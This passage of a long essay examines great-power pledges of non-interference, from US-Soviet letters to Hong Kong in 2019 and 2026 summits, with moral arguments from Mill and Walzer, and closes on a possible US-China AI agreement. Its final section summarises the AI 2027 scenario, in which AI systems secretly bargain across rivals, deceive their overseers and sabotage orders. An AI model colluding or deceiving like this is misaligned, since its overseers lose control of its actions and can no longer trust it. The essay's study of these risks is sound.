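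Moscow tried again on 7 June 2018, giving the State Department a draft letter modelled on those of 1933. Washington refused shortly before Trump and Putin met in Helsinki that July, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry source in TASS's *US avoids re-committing to non-interference in Russia’s internal affairs* (2018). The same source said the Americans had replied in 2017 that they did not understand how such an exchange could "further bilateral relations". A ministry source in TASS's *Russia ready to exchange non-interference guarantees with US, says source* said Washington also objected because it believed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 entitled it to promote democracy in Russia.

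This account comes from an anonymous Russian official, but it fits what the American official had said about democracy promotion. If it is accurate, the two governments were repeating their old quarrel over the Final Act, with Moscow relying on the non-intervention clause and Washington on the promise to promote human rights.

Putin himself offered the United States a non-interference pact on 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before its presidential election. *Putin Proposes Election Non-Interference Pact With U.S* (Brown, 2020) reported that he wanted guarantees covering "domestic affairs including elections", with particular attention to information technology. A month earlier someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden said they had confirmed a military nerve agent. The Russian Foreign Ministry was calling the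 Western reaction a "disinformation campaign". Under a pledge as broad as the one made in 1933, Moscow could have called Western criticism of the poisoning a breach.

Washington did not take up the offer. Its refusals left it free to support Russia's opposition but did little to protect anyone. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants, a leader of the GOLOS network, to five years in prison, and GOLOS closed that summer.

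### What each side counts as interference

Some analysts thought the refusals were a mistake, including Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Ivan Timofeev of the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow. In *Can Washington and Moscow Agree to Limit Political Interference?*, Charap and Timofeev (2019) did not try to agree on what had happened in 2016. They argued that threats and better defences would not stop interference, because major cyber powers would always be able to influence politics in other countries, and that both sides would have to restrain themselves.

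Charap and Timofeev's article shows how little the two governments' complaints overlap. The Americans object to the theft and publication of private emails, and to political advertising and campaigning on social media by bodies close to the Russian state. Moscow objects to American judgments of its elections, a complaint that many in Washington dismiss or regard as false equivalence. State-funded broadcasting is a further concern. Charap and Timofeev wanted each problem negotiated separately, so that deadlock over one would not block the rest.

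They considered the letters of 1933 a poor starting point, and thought a formal treaty impossible to verify and politically hopeless. They suggested a code of conduct that would be politically but not legally binding, with commitments such as these:

- Neither government would publish politically significant information that its agencies had obtained.
- Neither would authorise state, state-funded or "parastate" bodies to buy political advertisements on social media or run political campaigns.
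- Neither would publicly judge the other's elections before international observers had reported.

This would hurt Russian dissidents far less than a general pledge would. The rule on elections would only delay criticism, and Clinton's 2011 statement might have complied with it, because she spoke after international observers had published their preliminary findings. The commitments do not mention grants to civic groups, which the State Department official had refused to give up. They therefore offer the Kremlin little, and probably would not have satisfied a government that had expelled USAID over such grants.

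The word "authorise" is another weakness. Charap and Timofeev themselves warn against treating either state as a single actor, because agencies and individuals often pursue their own agendas. A government could therefore blame a social media campaign on people it had not authorised, much as Moscow disowned the Comintern in 1935. Each side could cite the code in a complaint, but the code would not settle who had broken it.

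According to Russia Matters, Joseph Nye of Harvard also wanted negotiated limits on interference in 2019, and in 2020 Jeffrey Mankoff and Andrey Kortunov called for a common understanding of what interference was. Supporters cited the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to reduce commercial cyber espionage. The political scientist Kimberly Marten told BuzzFeed News that it had done at least some good, and pointed to a 2016 finding by the security firm FireEye that Chinese hackers were attacking fewer American targets. This is only modest support, because the decline FireEye described began in 2014, before the agreement, and because stealing trade secrets is easier to define than interfering in politics.

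### Hong Kong in 2019

Trump reportedly made an oral promise to Beijing while the State Department was refusing to sign a pledge with Moscow. In June 2019 huge crowds in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The protesters soon also demanded democratic elections and an inquiry into police violence. The United States and China were fighting a trade war and trying to restart talks.

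In October CNN reported, citing two people familiar with the conversation, that Trump had told Xi in a phone call on 18 June that the United States would stay quiet about the protests in Hong Kong while trade talks continued. It also reported that the State Department had told Kurt Tong, the departing American consul general there, to cancel a speech about the protests he was due to give in Washington. Trump denied making the promise.

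The report became more credible the following year. John Bolton, who had been Trump's national security adviser at the time of the call, wrote in his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, that Trump told Xi the protests were a domestic Chinese matter and that he had instructed his advisers not to discuss them in public. Bolton had left on bad terms and wanted to damage Trump, but he gave his account under his own name. Trump also told Axios in June 2020 that he had held back sanctions over the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang because he was negotiating a trade deal, which was the same kind of bargain on a different issue.

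Trump's public conduct only partly fits the report that he had promised silence. On 1 August 2019 he called the protests "riots" and said that they were between Hong Kong and China. Later that month he warned that a violent crackdown would make a trade deal harder, and in September he told the United Nations that he expected Beijing to respect Hong Kong's freedoms.

A promise by Trump to Xi to stay silent about Hong Kong would not have recognised a sphere of influence, because Hong Kong is Chinese territory. Trump wanted progress on trade in return, rather than Xi's silence, so the exchange would have been closer to the one in 1933, when Moscow promised non-interference in return for something else.

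A president's promise of silence did not bind Congress. Under the American constitution a president conducts negotiations but cannot stop legislators from speaking, holding hearings or passing laws. In November 2019 the Senate passed the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act unanimously, and the House approved it by 417 votes to one. The Act required the State Department to report every year on whether Hong Kong was still autonomous enough to justify its special trading status, and it authorized sanctions on officials responsible for abuses. A companion law banned sales of tear gas and similar equipment to the Hong Kong police.

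Both margins were far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump signed the laws on 27 November. He objected in a statement that some provisions interfered with his constitutional authority over foreign policy. Days earlier he had said that he stood with Hong Kong but also with Xi. Beijing denounced the Act as interference in its internal affairs, suspended visits by American warships to Hong Kong, and announced sanctions on American organisations including NED, the foundation that had helped to finance the Polish underground. It still signed a preliminary trade agreement with the United States in January 2020.

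Beijing could not fairly accuse Trump of breaking his word by signing, since he had little choice. A president's promise of silence does not bind Congress, as Moscow had found in 1976, when Congress set up its Helsinki commission over Henry Kissinger's objections. Congress could authorise sanctions, but it depended on the president to choose the targets and timing, and Trump imposed none on Hong Kong officials until August 2020.

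By then China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Police had arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests, and in November 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition figures to between four and ten years in prison. Britain, which had ruled the city until 1997 and had no part in the trade talks, gave more practical help than the United States. It opened a new route to settlement for residents with a form of British nationality, and well over 100,000 people moved to Britain.

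### American restraint without a pledge, 2025–2026

During Trump's second term, the United States granted much of what Moscow had asked for in 2017 without signing anything. In the National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration declared a general preference for non-intervention and said it wanted good relations with other countries without imposing democratic or other social change on them. It promised to stop lecturing the Gulf monarchies about their forms of government. In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American embassies not to comment on the fairness of foreign elections unless a clear and compelling American interest required it. Charap and Timofeev had proposed only delaying such comments, in exchange for Russian commitments.

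The administration did not apply this restraint everywhere. It said in the same strategy that it wanted to encourage resistance within European countries to their current political direction, and claimed a special role in the Western Hemisphere under a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine. In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Russia and China condemned the operation but did not try to stop it.

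Funding for democracy groups abroad also shrank. The administration cancelled more than four-fifths of USAID's programmes and closed it as a separate agency in July 2025. It withheld funds that Congress had voted for NED and proposed abolishing NED's grant. NED sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to stop withholding the money. Congress then funded NED again for 2026. As over Hong Kong, legislators preserved a policy that the president had abandoned. By then, however, many of the groups that USAID had financed had laid off staff or closed.

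There is no sign that Washington made these cuts at the request of Moscow or Beijing or received anything for them, so they count as abstention. Officials said such programmes wasted money or did not serve American interests. The effect on a Russian or Chinese dissident who lost a grant was much the same as if there had been a deal.

### The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no pledge of non-interference and names no spheres of influence. It also does not mention artificial intelligence, which Washington and Beijing were discussing separately. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) puts the United States first in the title and calls Xi "State Chairman"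 instead of "President".

The declaration has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations so that it would respond better to global challenges and "conform to its fundamental mission of international peace and security". They planned to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products. They declared "the principle of state consent and respect for immunities of State officials" of paramount importance, and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". Finally, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

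The point about the Court bears most directly on people who resist a great power. None of the three countries is a member, but the Court can still try their citizens for crimes committed on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Its founding treaty does not exempt heads of state. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the Court's prosecutor and several of its judges, mainly over the cases against Israeli leaders.

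If "state consent" means the Court needs the agreement of the accused person's own government, the warrant for Putin would be invalid, and so would any future case against an American or Chinese official. The three governments did not say this outright, and they did not define abuse. Their declaration does not bind the Court or its member states, which remain free to carry out the warrant. It also leaves each of the three free to speak, broadcast, and give asylum and money to the others' opponents.

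Shenzhen makes one form of outside help less likely. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the International Criminal Court even when the country concerned is not a member, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. In May 2014 the United States voted to refer the war in Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. A government accused of crimes the Court can try could now quote Washington's own words about state consent to oppose another referral.

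The point on the United Nations is vaguer. When the leaders described its fundamental mission, they left out the promotion of human rights, which is also one of the purposes in its Charter. The omission may only reflect the brevity of a one-page text, since they announced no specific reform.

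## Whether it is wrong to leave a dependent population without help

Officials who kept out of a rival's sphere seldom discussed whether they owed anything to the people inside it. In the records of 1956 and 1968, they talked mostly about war, allies and elections. In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, doubted that anyone had yet considered non-interference "as a really moral question at all". He wanted a test for refusing to intervene as well as for intervening, because he thought refusing was sometimes as hard to justify.

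### Mill's rule and its exception

Mill's answer depends on who is oppressing the people. If they are fighting their own rulers, and those rulers rely only on strength they can raise at home, he thinks other countries should, as a general rule, do no more than openly express sympathy. He argues that freedom won for them by foreigners does not last. A people stays free only if enough of its members will fight for freedom, and fighting for it teaches them to value it. If they cannot overcome their own oppressors, Mill expects some general or faction to take away whatever the foreigners gave them.

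This reasoning fails when the people are fighting a foreign power, or a local tyrant whom foreign troops keep in place. They may be fit to govern themselves and still lose to a larger army. Outside help then restores a balance that the first intervention upset. Mill added that non-intervention is a moral rule only if despots obey it too, and he called intervention to enforce it "always moral, if not always prudent".

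Mill's example was Hungary. In 1848 Hungarian nationalists demanded home rule within the Austrian empire, and by the spring of 1849 they had defeated the Austrians in much of the country and proclaimed a republic. Russia then sent an army that helped Austria crush them. Mill was unsure whether England should have helped the Hungarians against Austria alone. But once Russia joined in, he thought, England should have announced that it would aid Hungary if Russia aided Austria. He accepted that England could not safely do this by itself, but believed that England and France together could have kept the Russians out. Instead they had to fight Russia five years later without a Hungarian ally.

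Hungary in 1956 closely fits Mill's exception. Soviet troops put down a rising that had already changed the government, and Mill counted any government that survives through foreign support as foreign, which would include János Kádár's. But his remedy was to threaten war, and he wrote before nuclear weapons existed. He accepted a nation's regard for its own safety as a limit, and that could excuse Washington for not sending an army. It is a much weaker excuse for silence, because Mill allowed outsiders to speak up even where he ruled out every other kind of help.

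Mill's exception is harder to apply to Poland in 1981. Polish soldiers imposed martial law, but Moscow had pressed for it and had massed troops near the border. The answer depends on whether a threat of invasion counts as foreign support. It probably should, because a dominant power seldom needs to invade if it can frighten the local government into carrying out the crackdown itself.

Mill applied this only to what he called civilised nations. He held that "barbarians" had no rights as nations, so his argument excluded most of the people the colonial powers later divided into spheres.

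### Walzer and his critics

The American political theorist Michael Walzer reworked the argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and dropped Mill's distinction between civilised and barbarian peoples. In a later commentary, *Mill's "A few words on non-intervention"*, Walzer (2007) recalled that opponents of the Vietnam War had been especially fond of Mill's essay. He noted that neither right nor left had been consistent. The right wanted to roll back Soviet rule in Europe, while many on the left would probably have supported an invasion to end apartheid in South Africa.

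Walzer treats a state as a self-determining community even when its people are not free. In his view, people who fight for freedom and lose have still settled their own affairs, whereas people who receive free institutions from an invading neighbour have not. Intervention therefore needs a justification, and Walzer allows it in three situations: when a distinct community is already fighting for independence, when a foreign army has already entered the country, and when rulers enslave or massacre people on such a scale that talk of self-determination is absurd.

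Walzer's exception for foreign armies applies even if one side in a civil war invited them, so Ernő Gerő's request for Soviet troops in October 1956 would not have ruled out intervention against them. His exceptions permit a government to act but do not require it to, so a government that stays out for fear of a general war does not violate them. His later essay *The politics of rescue* comes closer to a duty. When nobody else will act, it assigns the task to anyone "near enough and strong enough". This offers little to a dependent population, because the nearest strong state is usually the one that dominates it. Walzer warned that nearby rescuers might want to dominate the neighbourhood.

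David Luban and Charles Beitz thought Walzer was far too respectful of states. Luban argued in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) that Walzer had confused a community with the state that rules it. In Luban's view, states have rights only because people do, so a war can be just if it defends basic human rights and the harm it does is proportionate. Walzer answered that foreigners know too little about another society to judge its government, and must presume that the government fits the society. Luban replied that a government may fit its people only as a boot comes to fit the face it stands on. Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that a state's claim to be left alone depends on whether its institutions are just, or would become more just without outside interference.

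On either view, it matters much less whether an oppressive government is native or foreign. Husák's Czechoslovakia would have had no moral claim to non-interference even without the Soviet garrison. That alone would not justify an invasion, since Luban and Beitz must also count the people a war would kill. Hendrickson (1997), by contrast, criticised Walzer as too permissive about intervention. As a realist, he regarded the security and independence of states as the main protection for their citizens.

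Much of this dispute is about sending armies, but outsiders can also send money, as Americans did to Solidarity. Mill's wording would forbid that aid if the Polish government was a native one. His reason for the rule, that people should fight for their own freedom, would not forbid it, because the Poles who ran the printing presses took the risks themselves.

### The case for accepting spheres

Defenders of spheres reply that a moral argument about one uprising leaves out the war that helping it might cause. Graham Allison (2020), in *The New Spheres of Influence*, describes a letter from early 1945 in which the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to his colleague Charles Bohlen that they divide Europe with Moscow and "keep ourselves out of the Russian sphere and keep the Russians out of ours". Bohlen objected that "foreign policy of that kind cannot be made in a democracy". By 1947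 he had accepted that there were two worlds, and in 1956, as ambassador, he took John Foster Dulles's reassurance to Molotov and Zhukov.

Allison argues that American presidents stood by while the Soviet Union crushed its satellites because they knew nobody could win a nuclear war. He expects the same choice to recur with China and Russia, and calls the consequences for people who had relied on American protection "tragic". He thinks Washington can still condemn such acts, impose sanctions, refuse legal recognition and support local resisters, but doubts that these tools often change a decision that a great power regards as vital.

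*Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (O'Rourke and Shifrinson, 2022) gives a fuller account of how spheres might prevent war. A sphere gives a great power a buffer, so a crisis near its border is less alarming. It also lets rivals know where a challenge will meet force. The dominant power can stop its clients from fighting each other, and managing them leaves it less energy for adventures elsewhere. Rivals can also trade adjustments to their spheres, as the superpowers did over missiles in Cuba and Turkey in 1962.

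O'Rourke and Shifrinson say they are weighing a spheres-of-influence settlement, not recommending it, but they see "a powerful moral case" for one with Russia. In their view, American support for Ukraine and Georgia helped provoke Russian attacks, so refusing Russia a sphere may have hurt people in both countries as much as conceding one would have. They admit that Russia might have attacked anyway.

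The strength of this case depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a war would kill a third of a dependent population of ten million. A bargain that cuts the yearly risk of war by half a percentage point would save nearly 17,000 lives a year on average, many times the number who died in Hungary in 1956. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save about 330 a year, and the population might reasonably prefer to keep its outside support.

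Critics doubt that spheres of influence reduce the risk of war at all. Edel and Brands (2017), in *The disharmony of the Spheres*, warned that the United States would endanger itself by giving way to Russian and Chinese ambitions. Hal Brands, replying to Allison in 2020, pointed out that the Cold War spheres had not prevented dangerous crises over Berlin, and that a rising power may use a concession as a base for its next demand. He also expected Beijing and Moscow to run their spheres by coercion, since both governments see neighboring democracies as a threat. Brands (2025), in *The US Is Losing the Contest to Divide the World*, again argued that such a division was likelier to bring war than peace. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports that in a *Foreign Policy* essay of spring 2026 he described a possible world of competing regional empires, in which India and Turkey also claim domains.

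The debate has grown since the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026. That month Walt acknowledged the objection that spheres are unjust, but answered that they recur in world politics and that nobody can abolish them. An article in Defense Priorities' *U.S.-China symposium* (2026) likened resisting them to fighting gravity. According to Brown University's *Reconceptualizing Spheres of Influence with China*, Lyle Goldstein wants Washington and Beijing to recognise each other's spheres. In May, Stuenkel's *Spheres of Illusion* (2026) disputed Daniel Bessner's prediction that great powers would divide most of the world into spheres.

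Spheres of influence are hard to abolish, which is a reason to expect them and perhaps not to fight over them. But that doesn't settle whether a government may agree to stay silent about one in return for something it wants. The Bulwark's *The Problem with Permitting Putin’s “Sphere of Influence”* complains that Ukrainians suffer when Western governments concede Ukraine for the sake of peace and congratulate themselves for it.

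Definitions also affect how bad a sphere of influence looks. O'Rourke and Shifrinson say that a dominant power controls its neighbours' foreign policy, and that if it also determines their domestic policy it has an empire. Stuenkel's definition includes some domestic decisions, and he gives Poland and Hungary as examples. His definition is closer to what happened in 1968, when Moscow invaded Czechoslovakia over Alexander Dubček's domestic reforms even though he had stayed loyal to the Warsaw Pact. A sphere would be much easier to justify if the dominant power stayed out of its neighbours' domestic politics, but this was never the case in Eastern Europe.

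### Failing to help, promising not to help, and encouraging people first

Both sides tend to treat three different acts as one. A government may fail to help people who resist, promise their rulers' patron that it will not help them, or encourage them to resist and then leave them without help. Allison's history shows the difference between failing to help and promising not to. Kennan wanted a settlement with Moscow, while Bohlen came to accept a policy of strengthening the non-Soviet world and living with a Soviet sphere that the United States had not agreed to. Russia Matters' *Debate*, between Paul Saunders and the former ambassador Steven Pifer, is partly about the same difference. Saunders rejects any public acknowledgement of spheres and asks only for policies suited to regions where a rival is stronger or cares more.

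Failing to help when help is possible needs an excuse. Danger, cost and futility are all good excuses, but only while they last. Sending an army to Budapest in 1956 might have started a nuclear war, but sending printing ink to Warsaw in 1984 did not. Because Washington had not promised in 1956 to stay out, it was free to help when a safer way appeared. Such a promise would have bound it even after the original reason for staying out had gone.

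A promise not to interfere can also encourage repression by removing the dominant power's doubt about how outsiders will respond. Suppose it gains 4 by crushing a rising and loses 10 if outsiders respond with heavy sanctions. It will use force if it puts the chance of a response below 40 per cent. If a rival says nothing, the dominant power may put the chance at 50 per cent and hold back. If the rival credibly promises to do nothing, the chance falls to zero and the dominant power attacks. The promise has then helped to cause the repression, which is worse than failing to prevent it. If crushing the rising is worth 12 to the dominant power, the promise changes nothing, because it would attack even if it were certain of a response. Csaba Békés's account of 1956 suggests that the Soviet leaders were of this second kind, but a government making a promise can't know in advance which kind it faces.

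Promising not to help a dependent population may be wrong even if nobody owes it help and people often give up their own options. Suppose two neighbours both beat their children, and each stays silent about the other out of fear. That is bad enough, but it is worse if they agree never to call the police, because each then protects his own violence by promising not to help the other man's children. They would need more than fear to justify that agreement.

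A promise not to interfere might be justified if, without it, the great powers would fight a war that also killed people in the dependent countries. Its defenders make this argument, and it can succeed. But the promise is justified only by the safety it adds beyond what the powers would have if they stayed out without promising to. The West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 without such a promise, and no war with the Soviet Union followed. Peace did not require a promise in those two cases, but promises may still help in others, and O'Rourke and Shifrinson are right that clear limits reduce miscalculation.

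The defenders also ask for less than a full promise of non-interference. O'Rourke and Shifrinson say that a settlement still allows judgment and sanctions, so long as nobody tries to move the boundary, and Allison still counts support for resisters among the available tools. A rival might not accept these terms. In 2017 American officials understood the Russian offer to mean giving up democracy promotion, and a government that believes foreign money causes its protests will see each grant as an attempt to move the boundary. The promise with a good moral defence is therefore narrower than the one Moscow asked for.

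Encouraging people and then abandoning them is wrong for a different reason. In 1956, after years of American talk of liberation, many Hungarians counted on Western help. People who act on such a belief take risks they might otherwise refuse. The encouragement is what was wrong, even if sending troops later would have been reckless. It also creates an obligation to make amends, which can be partly met by granting asylum and pressing for the release of prisoners. A real promise of rescue may tempt leaders into doomed risings, but that is a separate worry because nobody is deceived.

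A public promise to the rival at least lets the resisters know not to expect help. A secret one can both abandon and mislead them, as it did in Greece, where the Communists kept hoping for help that Stalin had already agreed not to give. The honest course is to tell people early what help will not come, though the rival will hear it too. The NATO official who wanted to keep Moscow guessing in 1956 was also asking governments to keep the Hungarians guessing. Where lives depend on a false hope, honesty should probably come before keeping a rival uncertain. A government can say that it will send no troops without ruling out other help.

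### Trading away other people's claims

In Moscow in October 1944, Churchill suggested burning the paper on which he had just agreed to shares of influence in the Balkans. As Brands retells it, he feared that settling the fate of millions so casually might look cynical. One explanation is that he was trading away something that did not belong to him. A government can give up its own freedom to help Romanians, but only Romanians could give up their claim not to live under a foreign army, and nobody had asked them.

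A duty never to bargain over other people's claims would be too strict. Most peace settlements affect people who took no part in the negotiations, and refusing to compromise can prolong a war that kills them. A weaker duty avoids this problem. It forbids a government to accept a benefit for itself in return for dropping its support for people who have not agreed to the deal. Washington gave up its UN campaign over Hungary in exchange for an amnesty, so much of the benefit went to the prisoners. Trump reportedly promised silence about Hong Kong to help his trade talks, a deal that offered the protesters nothing. The duty can give way when the promise itself prevents a war, because the people who lose support would also benefit.

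The population's agreement is hard to obtain without free elections, but a government can sometimes ask someone the people trust. Lech Wałęsa, for example, publicly gave his opinion on whether the American sanctions on Poland, which also hurt ordinary Poles, should continue. A promise not to interfere can also be shorter and narrower than the rival would like. In June 1944 Roosevelt agreed to Churchill's plan for Greece and Romania only as a three-month trial.

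The Baltic states show that an outside power can preserve a country's claim to independence with little effort. After 1940 the United States did almost nothing that could have freed them, but it never recognised the Soviet annexation and kept accepting their diplomats, whose governments no longer existed at home. When they regained their independence in 1991, Washington resumed relations with them as states that had never lawfully ceased to exist.

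## A non-interference agreement between AI powers

For half a century, the United States could refuse to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states partly because it had never promised Moscow to stop objecting. Today the most likely parties to such a promise are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. An AI power is a state, or a company with a state's backing, that controls the most capable AI systems. The two governments hold official talks about AI, but neither has announced a promise not to interfere in the other's treatment of dissidents.

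### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

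Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their official statements together. The statements differ mainly in vocabulary, since the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) range from tariffs to giant pandas and include no pledge of non-interference.

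Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, accessing computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These are technical accidents, but the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had also agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A government that censors its own chatbots could easily decide that a foreign chatbot's political answers are an abuse.

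In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The public knows this only because Bessent told a television interviewer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The governments set the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

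Two presidents can agree on something as serious as human control of weapons without writing it down, so they could also make an unwritten agreement to keep quiet about each other's dissidents. Trump reportedly agreed to keep quiet about Hong Kong in 2019. The published texts therefore show only that there is no public agreement of this kind. According to Global Times (2026), Trump also told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", but earlier presidents had said the same, so the remark is weak evidence of a new concession.

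Most American specialists doubt that the talks will go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes instead that each country make its own systems safer for its own reasons and tell the other how it does so.

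### Sovereignty in China's AI documents

Beijing's own proposals suggest what it would want from a non-interference clause. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI products abroad. The initiative also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation, or intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025, also lists respect for sovereignty among its principles.

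This wording is broader than Principle VI of the Helsinki Final Act, which allows for speech. The Chinese initiative mentions lying to a foreign public and affecting its social system in the same sentence, although true statements can also affect a social system. Neither Chinese document is a treaty or creates a duty for the United States.

China's domestic rules show how its officials might apply the wording. Sheehan writes that China's first AI regulations aimed to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. The measures also let regulators act against services from abroad that break these rules.

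The United States also has reason to want a clause about manipulation, since its intelligence agencies have accused Russia and China of running covert campaigns on American social media. Washington and Beijing could therefore sign the same clause but interpret it differently, as Washington and Moscow did in Helsinki.

### What AI writers say about dividing power

The usual worry about AI and repression is lock-in, in which a set of rulers or values becomes so secure that it could last indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the most detailed argument that this is possible in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work humans do. Regimes ordinarily change because rulers die, successors have other ideas, officials disobey, or the founders' instructions become vague or fall out of use.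 They argue that a regime staffed by AI systems could avoid all of these. It could store a detailed record of its goals with almost no copying errors, consult an AI that understood what the founders meant, and replace any official who drifted from those goals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself against outside threats, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

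The argument concerns one dominant institution, so applying it to two powers that agree to leave each other alone extends it. Each power would use AI to secure itself at home, and the agreement would protect it from its strongest outside threat, the other power. Both regimes could then become very durable without either conquering the other. This would require both sides to keep the agreement for a very long time, and none of the historical bargains lasted even fifty years.

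The philosopher William MacAskill reached similar conclusions in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that decisions made in the next few decades could shape the future permanently, partly because defending territory may become much easier than attacking it, so whoever holds it at the start could keep it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse consider a more hopeful possibility, in which groups with different values trade, each giving up what it cares about less. They warn that this works badly if only a few people hold power or if groups extort concessions with threats. Neither essay is about spheres of influence, but the warning about concentrated power applies to a dependent population, which would have nothing to offer in such a trade.

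American and Chinese AI systems make a deal in both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In the first, they negotiate a peace and design a common successor to enforce it. The successor shares neither country's goals and kills nearly everyone. In the second, the Americans keep control of their AI, which secretly bargains with the Chinese one. The public sees a peace treaty, while the Chinese AI agrees to betray the Communist Party in return for a share of resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup and elections follow.

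In the second ending, the protesters have an extremely powerful ally they know nothing about, which is the opposite of being abandoned. The ending is fiction and proves nothing about what would happen, but it raises a problem for any non-interference agreement that governments ask AI systems to keep, because a government may be unable to tell whether the systems are keeping it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. They expect that if one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the last resort, strikes on data centres. This deterrence requires constant spying on rivals' AI projects, which a treaty against every kind of interference would ban. A narrower agreement that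 barred only interference with each other's citizens would still let spies watch data centres.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track specialised chips, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously, including Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Such an agreement does not require silence about political prisoners, but Beijing might ask for it in return. Since MIRI believes that human survival is at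 stake, its supporters would find that hard to refuse.

### What a clause could forbid

An agreement that mentioned AI and internal affairs together could naturally cover all four subjects in the table below. The harm a clause did would depend on its wording.

| Subject | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No fake people, forged evidence or hidden state sponsorship | No AI content meant to change opinion across the border |
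| Model access | No promise either way | Each power keeps the other's citizens off its models |
| Leaks | Governments do not publish what their agencies steal | Governments also stop newspapers and websites from publishing |
| Asylum | No mention | Each power turns away or sends back the other's dissidents |

Persuasion is the most likely subject of an agreement, because both governments already complain about it. A language model can hold separate conversations with a million people, adapt its argument to each of them, and pretend to be a neighbour. Most people would think it reasonable to ban this, but it is hard to define manipulation in a way that doesn't also cover true statements.

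Suppose a student in Shanghai asks an American chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and it answers accurately that soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. If the treaty defines manipulation by its effect, the answer may be a breach, because the student now thinks worse of her government. If it defines manipulation by purpose, Beijing can say that the American company trained the model to embarrass China. The answer is safe only if the treaty defines manipulation by method, as inventing evidence or deceiving people about who is speaking.

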